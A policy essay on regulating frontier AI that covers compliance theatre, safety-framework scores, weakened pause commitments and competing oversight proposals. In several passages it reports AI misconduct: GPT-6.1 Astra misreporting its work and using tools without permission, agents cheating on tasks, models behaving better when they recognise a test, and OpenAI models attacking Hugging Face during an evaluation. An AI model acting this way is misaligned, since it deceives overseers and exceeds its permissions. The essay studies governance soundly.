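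Written reasons for exceptions would help keep guidance from hardening into rules. Under what Parrillo calls "principled flexibility", an agency that lets one firm depart from guidance publishes an explanation and then treats similar cases the same way. Many agencies struggle to do this because each request takes staff time and often a senior official's approval. A frontier AI regulator should get fewer requests because there are only a handful of frontier developers. It would sometimes have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish the principle behind its decision.

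Officials can abandon these remedies as easily as they can rewrite guidance. In 2019, President Trump issued an executive order that tightened federal agencies' procedures for guidance. President Biden revoked it on his first day in office, a decision that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* criticizes. A legislature that wants such safeguards to survive a change of government has to put them in the statute.

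## How compliance theatre arises

Firms can also change what a broad duty means. They decide which policies, committees and reports to create in response, and regulators and courts may come to accept these as what the law requires. If these measures don't reduce the risk the law is aimed at, the result is compliance theatre. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that doesn't know what a duty requires will naturally start with something it can show an inspector.

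### From a vague duty to a visible structure

The best-known research on this process concerns discrimination at work. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, sex or religion, among other grounds, but left open much of what counted as discrimination. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later among judges. They call this legal endogeneity, because the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it regulates.

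A personnel department sets up a grievance procedure, partly because the company's lawyers expect it to help in a lawsuit, and other employers gradually copy it. Once most large employers have one, it looks like something a responsible employer does. A judge can't observe why a manager passed somebody over for promotion, but can read the procedure. Some judges only mention it, some treat it as relevant evidence, and some defer to it, inferring that the employer treated people fairly without asking whether the procedure works. Edelman and colleagues found that deference increased over time in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999.

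The Supreme Court made such structures part of the law in two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. Under these rulings, an employer can sometimes escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the protection it offered. A court learns very little about the employer's care from the staff handbook alone, and more from asking whether employees trusted the complaints procedure.

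Other fields of American law also reward internal compliance programmes. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) found that environmental, securities and health care law, among others, reduced or removed an organisation's liability if it could show that its programme was "effective". The article found little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct, and growing evidence that many were largely for show.

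The federal guidelines for sentencing companies show how large the reward can be. A convicted company starts with five culpability points, which sets its fine at one to two times a base amount. An effective compliance programme removes three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times. On a base amount of $10 million, the fine falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Suppose that a token programme costs $1 million and a serious one $8 million. If the court can't tell them apart, both earn the same reduction, and a company saves $7 million by choosing the token one. Judges have very rarely granted this reduction, which suggests that they are hard to persuade, but prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company.

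Frontier AI laws in the American states started much closer than discrimination law did to treating a formal structure as compliance. In a discrimination case, a judge can always look past the grievance procedure and ask whether the employer discriminated. But California's SB 53 mainly requires the framework itself, so legislators have already accepted the structure as compliance.

### Vague and precise accounting standards

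Accounting researchers have tested whether precise rules prevent compliance theatre by comparing vague and precise versions of the same requirement, often one on accounting for leases.

A company that leases a machine for most of its working life has more or less bought it on credit. Until 2019, the American accounting standard required the company to record the lease as a debt if it met any of several tests, one of which was whether the lease covered at least 75% of the machine's life. The equivalent test in the international standard of the time was whether it covered "the major part". A lease of seven years and five months on a ten-year machine fell just below the American threshold, so the company could keep the debt off its balance sheet. Under the international wording, an executive would have to explain why 74% was not the major part.

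Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments on how chief financial officers handle such choices. They varied the precision of the standard and the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. Officers who applied the less precise standard were less likely to report in the way that flattered the company's accounts. They also agreed with one another more, as Braithwaite's theory of legal certainty would predict. A strong audit committee made officers more cautious under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

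A vague standard can make people cautious because it sets no exact limit that they can stay just within. An executive who applies the 75% test can defend a lease of 74% by pointing to the number, but one who applies "the major part" has to imagine how a regulator or jury would later see the decision. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), which describes the participants as nearly 100 American financial reporting executives, suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain the result.

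Evidence from real audits is more mixed. For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm to recall times when they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts. Where a standard was precise, managers tended to restructure the transaction to meet the letter of the standard. Where it was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction alone and argue for a convenient judgement. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction in both situations, perhaps because they had no clear breach to point to. The study shows that managers attempted manipulation under both kinds of standard, but it can't show which kind produced more, because the sample contains only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered.

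*The standard-setters' toolkit* examined Australian and British companies, and in one test Canadian ones, that moved from national to international accounting standards. It found that neither an explicit instruction to apply a principle nor the removal of numerical tests made companies materially more likely to record leases as debts. Accountants may have kept using the old percentages as rules of thumb, which would be an example of the convergence Schauer described. The executives in the experiments, by contrast, considered an invented lease, with no established practice at their company and no auditor to negotiate with.

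Vague standards therefore don't always make firms cautious, and enforcement probably explains some of the difference. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which principles lead to more informative reports but are harder to enforce, so the better choice depends partly on the size of the penalties. An American executive who keeps a debt off the balance sheet risks questions from an auditor, an investigation and a shareholder lawsuit. SB 53's penalties are small for a large frontier developer, so the fear of later judgement that made financial officers careful is probably weaker in California.

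Regulators of frontier AI are also more likely to fall back on procedures because they can't directly check the result. An auditor can read a lease and work out how long it lasts, but nobody can directly observe the chance that an AI model will help to cause a catastrophe. Judges in discrimination cases likewise fell back on procedures because they couldn't see a manager's prejudice.

### Scores for frontier AI frameworks

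*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the topic, 50% if it addressed the topic but left important gaps, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. The weighted averages ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies could have promised much more by copying others, since a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

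The frameworks were weakest on the elements that would make them hard to satisfy with paperwork. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Nine scored zero on looking for unidentified risks, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Procedural elements are more common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all 12 policies covered accountability and how the company would update the policy, but only eight contained conditions for halting development and seven covered capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities.

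A company can create a safety committee without giving it power over decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 90% for having such a committee but 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, because leaders may decide without it.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American university scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Their evidence included test results, past incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers as well as frameworks, which five of the nine companies had published.

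| Company | Framework text, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The percentages in the table measure only the text of the companies' frameworks. They can show whether a regulator would find anything definite to enforce, but not whether a company keeps its promises or whether its thresholds are in the right place. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company would score badly if it had good private practices but a short document, and well if it had an ambitious document that it ignored. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Companies outside the leading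 five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas, or it may be easier to promise strict safeguards for a model that isn't very dangerous.

The Index comes closer to measuring conduct, but the Future of Life Institute couldn't verify what companies told it, and only five of the nine answered its questionnaire. Neither scorer is entirely detached. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

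### Commitments that developers softened

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Under its revised policy, the company only considers a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Yet the framework's grade rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to B- in July 2026. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also gave the company credit for detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. A longer, better organised framework can therefore earn a higher grade even after losing its most demanding commitment.

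The case for flexibility, as Stelling and colleagues summarise it, is that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If passing a threshold means stopping work, the people who judge whether a model has passed it have a strong reason to conclude that it has not. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A pause by one company might then reduce its influence without making the world safer.

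That argument is reasonable for each company separately but creates a problem when they all adopt it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found weaker pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If each company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, one company's decision can lower the standard for the rest without any of them breaking a promise.

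Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks with less explanation. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In the next version, the threshold was only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The new version let the company justify a release by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models. But it also covered risks that the old one had left out, including manipulation.

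In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outside testers examine its safeguards. It had also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

Such changes affect enforcement, because a developer can't easily break a promise that it "may" do something. Many American health organisations similarly came to treat security measures labelled "addressable" as optional. A company can also weaken a commitment without editing it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. SB 53 already requires a published justification for material changes, but it doesn't set a standard for the quality of that justification.

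### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company did so because of problems found in internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

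This is better evidence than any score for a framework. If OpenAI had run its tests only for display, its leaders would have had no reason to act on a bad result, especially in public. Its safety staff could evidently influence a release, even though the company's framework lets leaders overrule them.

However, cancelling the model may have been less of a commercial sacrifice than it first appears. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so customers already had something new. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. A model that misreports its work and acts without permission is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted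 would be a harder test. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case, and one decision doesn't reveal what standard OpenAI applies or whether it would keep to that standard if a competitor were about to overtake it. Cancelling a public release also doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model.

### Measuring results

A regulator can make compliance theatre less rewarding by looking at how models behave. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300.

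The two companies whose safeguards held also had the highest framework scores, which counts against the view that frameworks are nothing but theatre. With only four companies, though, this match would occur by chance one time in six. Models from the same company can also behave very differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. A reader of Google's framework could not have predicted the gap between its two models.

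Test results can become a new form of compliance theatre once a law attaches consequences to them. If a regulator allowed agents to cheat in at most 5% of runs, a developer would have a reason to train its model on similar tasks until it cheated in 4.9%, much as managers shortened leases to 74% of an asset's economic life to stay under a 75% accounting threshold. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and a regulator could also change the tests often. But a model might behave better when it recognises a test, and no test measures a rare catastrophe directly. Bad results are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than good results are as proof of safety.

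### Unannounced checks and outside reviews

A frontier developer that knows the date of a review can prepare for it, as the Oakden care home could. Preparing is much harder if an official may ask, on any day, for the records of a model that staff are already using.

Such checks can work even when they are small. Suppose a developer makes hundreds of safety-related decisions a year and skips a promised step in 20% of them. An official who checks ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who checks three has a 49% chance. If the developer chooses the ten, the official may find no failures.

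*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners on site could see whether a safety committee ever delays anything, which no document would reveal. But their presence would not be enough if they were too few or too trusting. The Royal Bank of Scotland failed despite frequent meetings with its supervisors.

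A third-party review can miss compliance theatre if it checks only whether a developer followed its procedures. Before revising its framework in 2026, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that brief could discover that Anthropic had skipped a test, but would have no reason to report that the test was too easy. Procedural reviews are still useful because they expose broken promises, and reviewers can do them without settling disputes about what is safe. To detect theatre, a reviewer must also be free to judge whether a procedure achieves its purpose, and should not depend on the developer for future income.

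### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a procedure has no effect on decisions. They can see whether managers read a risk report before approving a release or only ask for it afterwards. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. The protection is narrow, so an engineer on another team who notices that a safeguard is switched off may not be covered.

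Whistleblowing channels can themselves be compliance theatre. The Future of Life Institute therefore grades a company's written policy separately from its record. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy by mid-2026, and even the best policies scored close to zero on standards for investigating a complaint. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

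Some reviewers gave credit to companies with no reported cases of retaliation, while others thought there was nothing to evaluate. A company might have no complaints because its safety work is good, or because nobody dares to complain. A regulator could learn more by interviewing a random selection of safety staff in private and asking each when a safety concern last changed a decision.

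## Could frontier AI laws work without guidance

A regulator can use unannounced checks and private interviews to find out how a developer behaves without first specifying how it should behave. Some proposals for frontier AI law rely on this kind of oversight and would have governments hold off on detailed guidance for now. Others are based on the view that a duty achieves little until the government decides what counts as meeting it. All of them make assumptions about the technology and the regulator, and events in 2025 and 2026 have tested several of those assumptions.

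### Principles now and rules later

Schuett and colleagues make the most careful case for starting without detailed guidance. For each requirement in a law, they ask what the maximum level of detail should be and who should write the details. A requirement can safely be specific when people understand the risk and know what conduct reduces it. The case for detail is also stronger when legal certainty matters a lot, or when companies' interests differ sharply from the public's. The legislature, a regulator or a standards body could write the details. The choice depends on which of them has the expertise, can update the text quickly enough and has interests that match the law's aim, and on whether a higher authority can oversee its work.

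Schuett and colleagues applied this method to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. Duties to report information could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what they want to see and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Duties to test models for dangerous capabilities had to stay abstract, because they judged such testing to be "more art than science". Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, is a particular challenge because the best technique varies from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise against too much detail even in voluntary standards, which would rule out most guidance on testing, regardless of who writes it.

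This advice also calls for heavy supervision. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a model. Officials might work permanently in its offices, and they would need the power to correct bad practices. Independent bodies would also test models and check that developers followed their own policies. Regulators would urgently need to build enough expertise to judge a safety case without outside help.

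Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendations. Most have held up well.

| Assumption | Events of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly supported, though attacks by AI agents are now well documented |
| Many safety practices are still new | Supported: OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly supported: outsiders still need developers' permission to test unreleased models |
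| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported: four leading developers weakened their commitments to pause |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported: the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began |
| Regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can handle uncertainty | Supported for developers, but uncertainty also makes enforcement harder |

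The two assumptions about regulators are in tension. Judging a safety case may well be easier than writing detailed rules for one, but an official with little expertise could still do both badly. In 2026 the EU's AI Office found documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, so its staff could evidently tell when evidence was missing. It is harder to tell whether a complete, well-written safety case is wrong.

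The assumption about uncertainty is only about whether developers can handle it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the ambiguity in its framework caused the company little trouble, but it made things difficult for the people trying to hold OpenAI to its commitment, because they had no official interpretation to rely on.

American state laws are a poor test of this proposal because the states enacted broad duties before building the supervision meant to accompany them. The history of nuclear power is also inconclusive. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the government initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI companies know more about their technology than the government does.

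### Disclosure first

California chose a lighter version of the same idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called its approach "trust but verify", and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, expanded the bill to follow it, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Safety advocates had disagreed about a draft of the report. Some welcomed its support for third-party audits, while critics wanted tougher compliance rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025).

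Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie report on SB 53, give the best argument for waiting, which is that guidance issued too early can entrench a method that doesn't work. Suppose five developers test for hacking ability in five different ways. After a year of incidents, officials could compare which tests had given a warning. If the state had recommended one test at the start, all five developers would probably have used it, and officials would have learned only whether that test worked. Developers would also have built teams and software around it, and would resist changing it.

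This argument depends on evidence reaching people who can use it. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the law exempts reports of critical safety incidents and of risks from internal use from public records requests. This protects sensitive details but prevents outside researchers from making the comparison themselves. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's reporting rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and accept that the state needs better information about serious incidents and stronger evaluators.

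California also relies more on trusting developers than on verification. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that state law neither requires developers to undergo audits nor sets a substantive standard that models must meet before release. Disclosure can show that a developer's tests are weak, but by itself it gives nobody the power to demand better ones.

Acting on the evidence also takes time. Moses explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless lawmakers use a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. If officials spot a problem in early 2027 and lawmakers pass a bill that autumn, the law will normally apply from January 2028. An agency with the power to issue guidance could respond within weeks. A state that wants to gather evidence first therefore has good reason to create that power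 at the outset, even if the agency waits to use it.

### A dedicated British regulator

Britain's existing regulators mostly oversee how companies use AI. The FCA can question a bank about the model that advises its customers, but it doesn't supervise the company that trained the model. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI to fill this gap. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most powerful models, but had not done so when the proposal appeared in July 2025.

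A dedicated regulator could build up and retain expertise as its staff reviewed safety cases, then write guidance once they were confident they knew what good work looks like. In Britain, a new regulator could get technical help from the AI Security Institute, a public body that already tests frontier models. One body would also be clearly responsible if supervision failed. Under SB 53, by contrast, California divides responsibility for incident reports, penalties and reviews of definitions among three offices.

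British experience suggests that such a regulator would still need to publish guidance. The FSA was a dedicated regulator with broad principles, yet it had a large Handbook. HSE and the FCA also explain the duties they enforce at length. Giving a regulator flexible powers tends to postpone guidance rather than remove the need for it. A regulator may also fail to supervise firms closely, as the FSA did with Northern Rock.

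Britain would also have less influence over most frontier developers than California or the federal government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly for a world market and could delay a British release if the regulator made unusual demands. Britain therefore has a reason to keep its requirements close to those elsewhere, which is easier when other governments and companies can read what Britain requires.

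### Binding minimum standards

ARI's August 2026 blueprint would have the federal government decide what is adequate. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything.

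Developers would still write their own frameworks, but each framework would have to meet binding federal standards. It would have to address five areas of risk, including offensive cyber capability. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests a model, why those methods are sufficient, what results trigger stronger safeguards, and when it will notify the government. These duties would also apply to models a developer uses only internally.

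Officials would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' commitments, government testing, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. ARI insists that developers may contribute to a standard but must not write it. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every company, which addresses the weakness of relying on industry custom.

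ARI also separates two checks that an auditor can easily confuse: whether a developer follows its framework ("compliance assurance") and whether the framework is good enough ("adequacy assurance"). Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but the government would never delegate the judgment of adequacy. Verifiers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. For dangers that the standards did not cover, senior officials could order a developer to stop, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

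The plan works only if Congress is willing to create the system and the federal government can hire and keep enough experts. ARI proposes special hiring and pay powers, such as those of the national laboratories. Government staff would do all the examining at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which protects against a permanent mistake, although nine years is a very long time in AI.

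California's government moved toward the same position in November 2026. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

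*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, lists further recommendations that California license verifiers, shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and consider having officials assign verifiers to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

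The change from the 2025 report, which had favoured transparency, took only 17 months. SB 53 contributed little to it, although supporters of disclosure could say that their approach is meant to produce evidence first and stricter law later. The California governor's September order cited AI agents that had defeated security protocols, as well as apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the best-known of the attacks by agents.

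The people quoted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) welcomed the new recommendations, but the governor's office chose the comments, so they aren't a fair measure of opinion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "excellent" but noted that it left the legislature to decide who would select and pay the verifiers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, particularly liked the combination of government standards and independent checks. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly with the legislature.

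Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and an earlier contributor to *Trust but Verify*, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Newsom said on November 23 that officials had drafted a bill and that lawmakers should pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A binding standard could also face a challenge from the federal government. Moses writes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

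### Where the proposals disagree

How quickly guidance goes out of date depends partly on what it contains. A required score on a named hacking test might last a few months. Advice to test the version the company will release, with tools that a real attacker could obtain, should last for years. The warning in *Trust but Verify* about entrenching weak methods applies strongly to the score and only slightly to the advice. In the cost model described earlier, guidance had to last nearly four months to be worth writing, so the advice would easily meet that threshold.

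ARI's standards could entrench a weak method in a different way, because each new standard must provide at least as much protection as the last. Suppose the first standard requires 200 hours of testing by human experts, and automated testers later find more weaknesses in two hours. ARI would let the regulator change the requirement, but only after showing that the new method was at least as good, which is difficult when nobody can measure the risk directly. A cautious official might keep the 200 hours and add the automated test. This would be safe, but it would take up expert time that could be better used elsewhere.

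Regulators who could not write a detailed rule may still be able to judge whether a company has met a general duty, depending on what they have to assess. An official who couldn't design a hacking test can still notice that the testers used an old version of the model, or ask why they gave it no internet access. But deciding whether two weeks of testing is enough takes much the same knowledge as writing a rule about how long to test. If the official lacks that knowledge, leaving the duty vague just moves the problem from drafting to supervision. Inspectors at England's Care Quality Commission had similar trouble when they had to rate services without clear descriptions of each rating.

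A government is better placed than a developer to set out in writing how much risk the public should bear, because that is partly a political choice over which engineers have no special authority. A government could state that a release must not enable a lone amateur to shut down a hospital's computers, even if it did not know how to test for that. Developers could then compete to find the best test. The EU's code leaves both the aim and the method largely to developers, although the case for deferring to them applies mainly to the method.

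Safe harbours can weaken a developer's incentive to do more than official guidance requires. If an extra month of testing costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents $10 million of harm on average. A developer that would have to pay for the accident has a good reason to do the testing. But if following the guidance made it immune from lawsuits, it would save nothing by going further, apart from protecting its reputation. ARI therefore proposes that neither compliance nor a favourable examination should protect a developer from liability under other laws.

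The FCA's safe harbour is much narrower, since it covers only how the regulator treats a firm. A frontier AI regulator could likewise promise not to penalise developers who follow its guidance, but leave courts free to award compensation to people who were harmed. Developers would get some certainty and still have a financial reason to do more than the guidance recommended. They would no doubt prefer the broader protection, which an early version of SB 813 came close to giving them.

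Supervision could replace published guidance more easily in this field than in most, because a regulator can speak to each of a handful of developers in person. It could also keep its tests secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. But if a developer's rivals' cases stay private, neither it nor the public can tell whether officials are treating them all the same way. New officials also need to know what their predecessors accepted, which was a problem in the supervision of Northern Rock. A regulator could meet both concerns by publishing what it expects a test to establish and keeping the test itself private.

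### Testing for dangerous cyber capability

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model, and its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can break into at least eight of ten simulated company networks. After two weeks of testing, the model has broken into six, but the testers gave it only basic tools. With the better tools that many criminals already use, it would have broken into nine.

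Under principles with close oversight, the law might require only "adequate" testing. A developer submits a safety case, and an official asks what tools the testers used, finds them too basic, and orders another test, which gives the true result. The oversight works here only because the official thought to ask about the tools. Other developers won't learn that basic tools are inadequate unless the regulator publishes that finding.

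Under a disclosure-first approach, the developer completes the two weeks of testing it promised, publishes an accurate summary, and releases the model with the weaker safeguards. Independent researchers may soon discover what the model can really do, and their findings may lead to a better law. If customers use the model to break into hospitals in the meantime, the developer has still followed its framework. The attorney general may find another legal basis for a lawsuit, but only after the damage is done. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

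A dedicated British regulator could ask the same question about tools and have the AI Security Institute repeat the test. If it found the same fault at two or three companies, it could publish guidance that testers should use whatever a capable attacker could obtain. Every developer would then know this expectation before it began testing. The result would still depend on the regulator having enough access and authority to require another test before the release.

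Under ARI's blueprint, federal evaluators would test the model themselves. If they used it to break into nine networks, the developer would have crossed its own threshold and would need to add the stronger safeguards. If the developer disputed what safeguards were adequate, ARI would have it stop until the dispute was resolved. But if a poor federal standard required only two weeks of testing with basic tools, an examiner checking compliance would find nothing wrong, and someone would need to notice that the standard itself was inadequate. California's recommendations face a similar risk if the state's verifiers check models only against its baseline.

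A better test can also be more dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, before release. A rule requiring realistic tools but not a secure test environment could have made such an escape from the test more likely. ARI's blueprint and California's recommendations cover models before release, so an examiner could inspect the test environment before the test began.

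Different parts of the duty to test therefore call for different treatment. Engineers have long known how to isolate a computer from outside networks, so a law could already require isolation fairly precisely, along with a record of any connection the test needs. By Schuett and colleagues' criteria, that requirement can be more specific than one on elicitation, because the best elicitation method may change with the next model.
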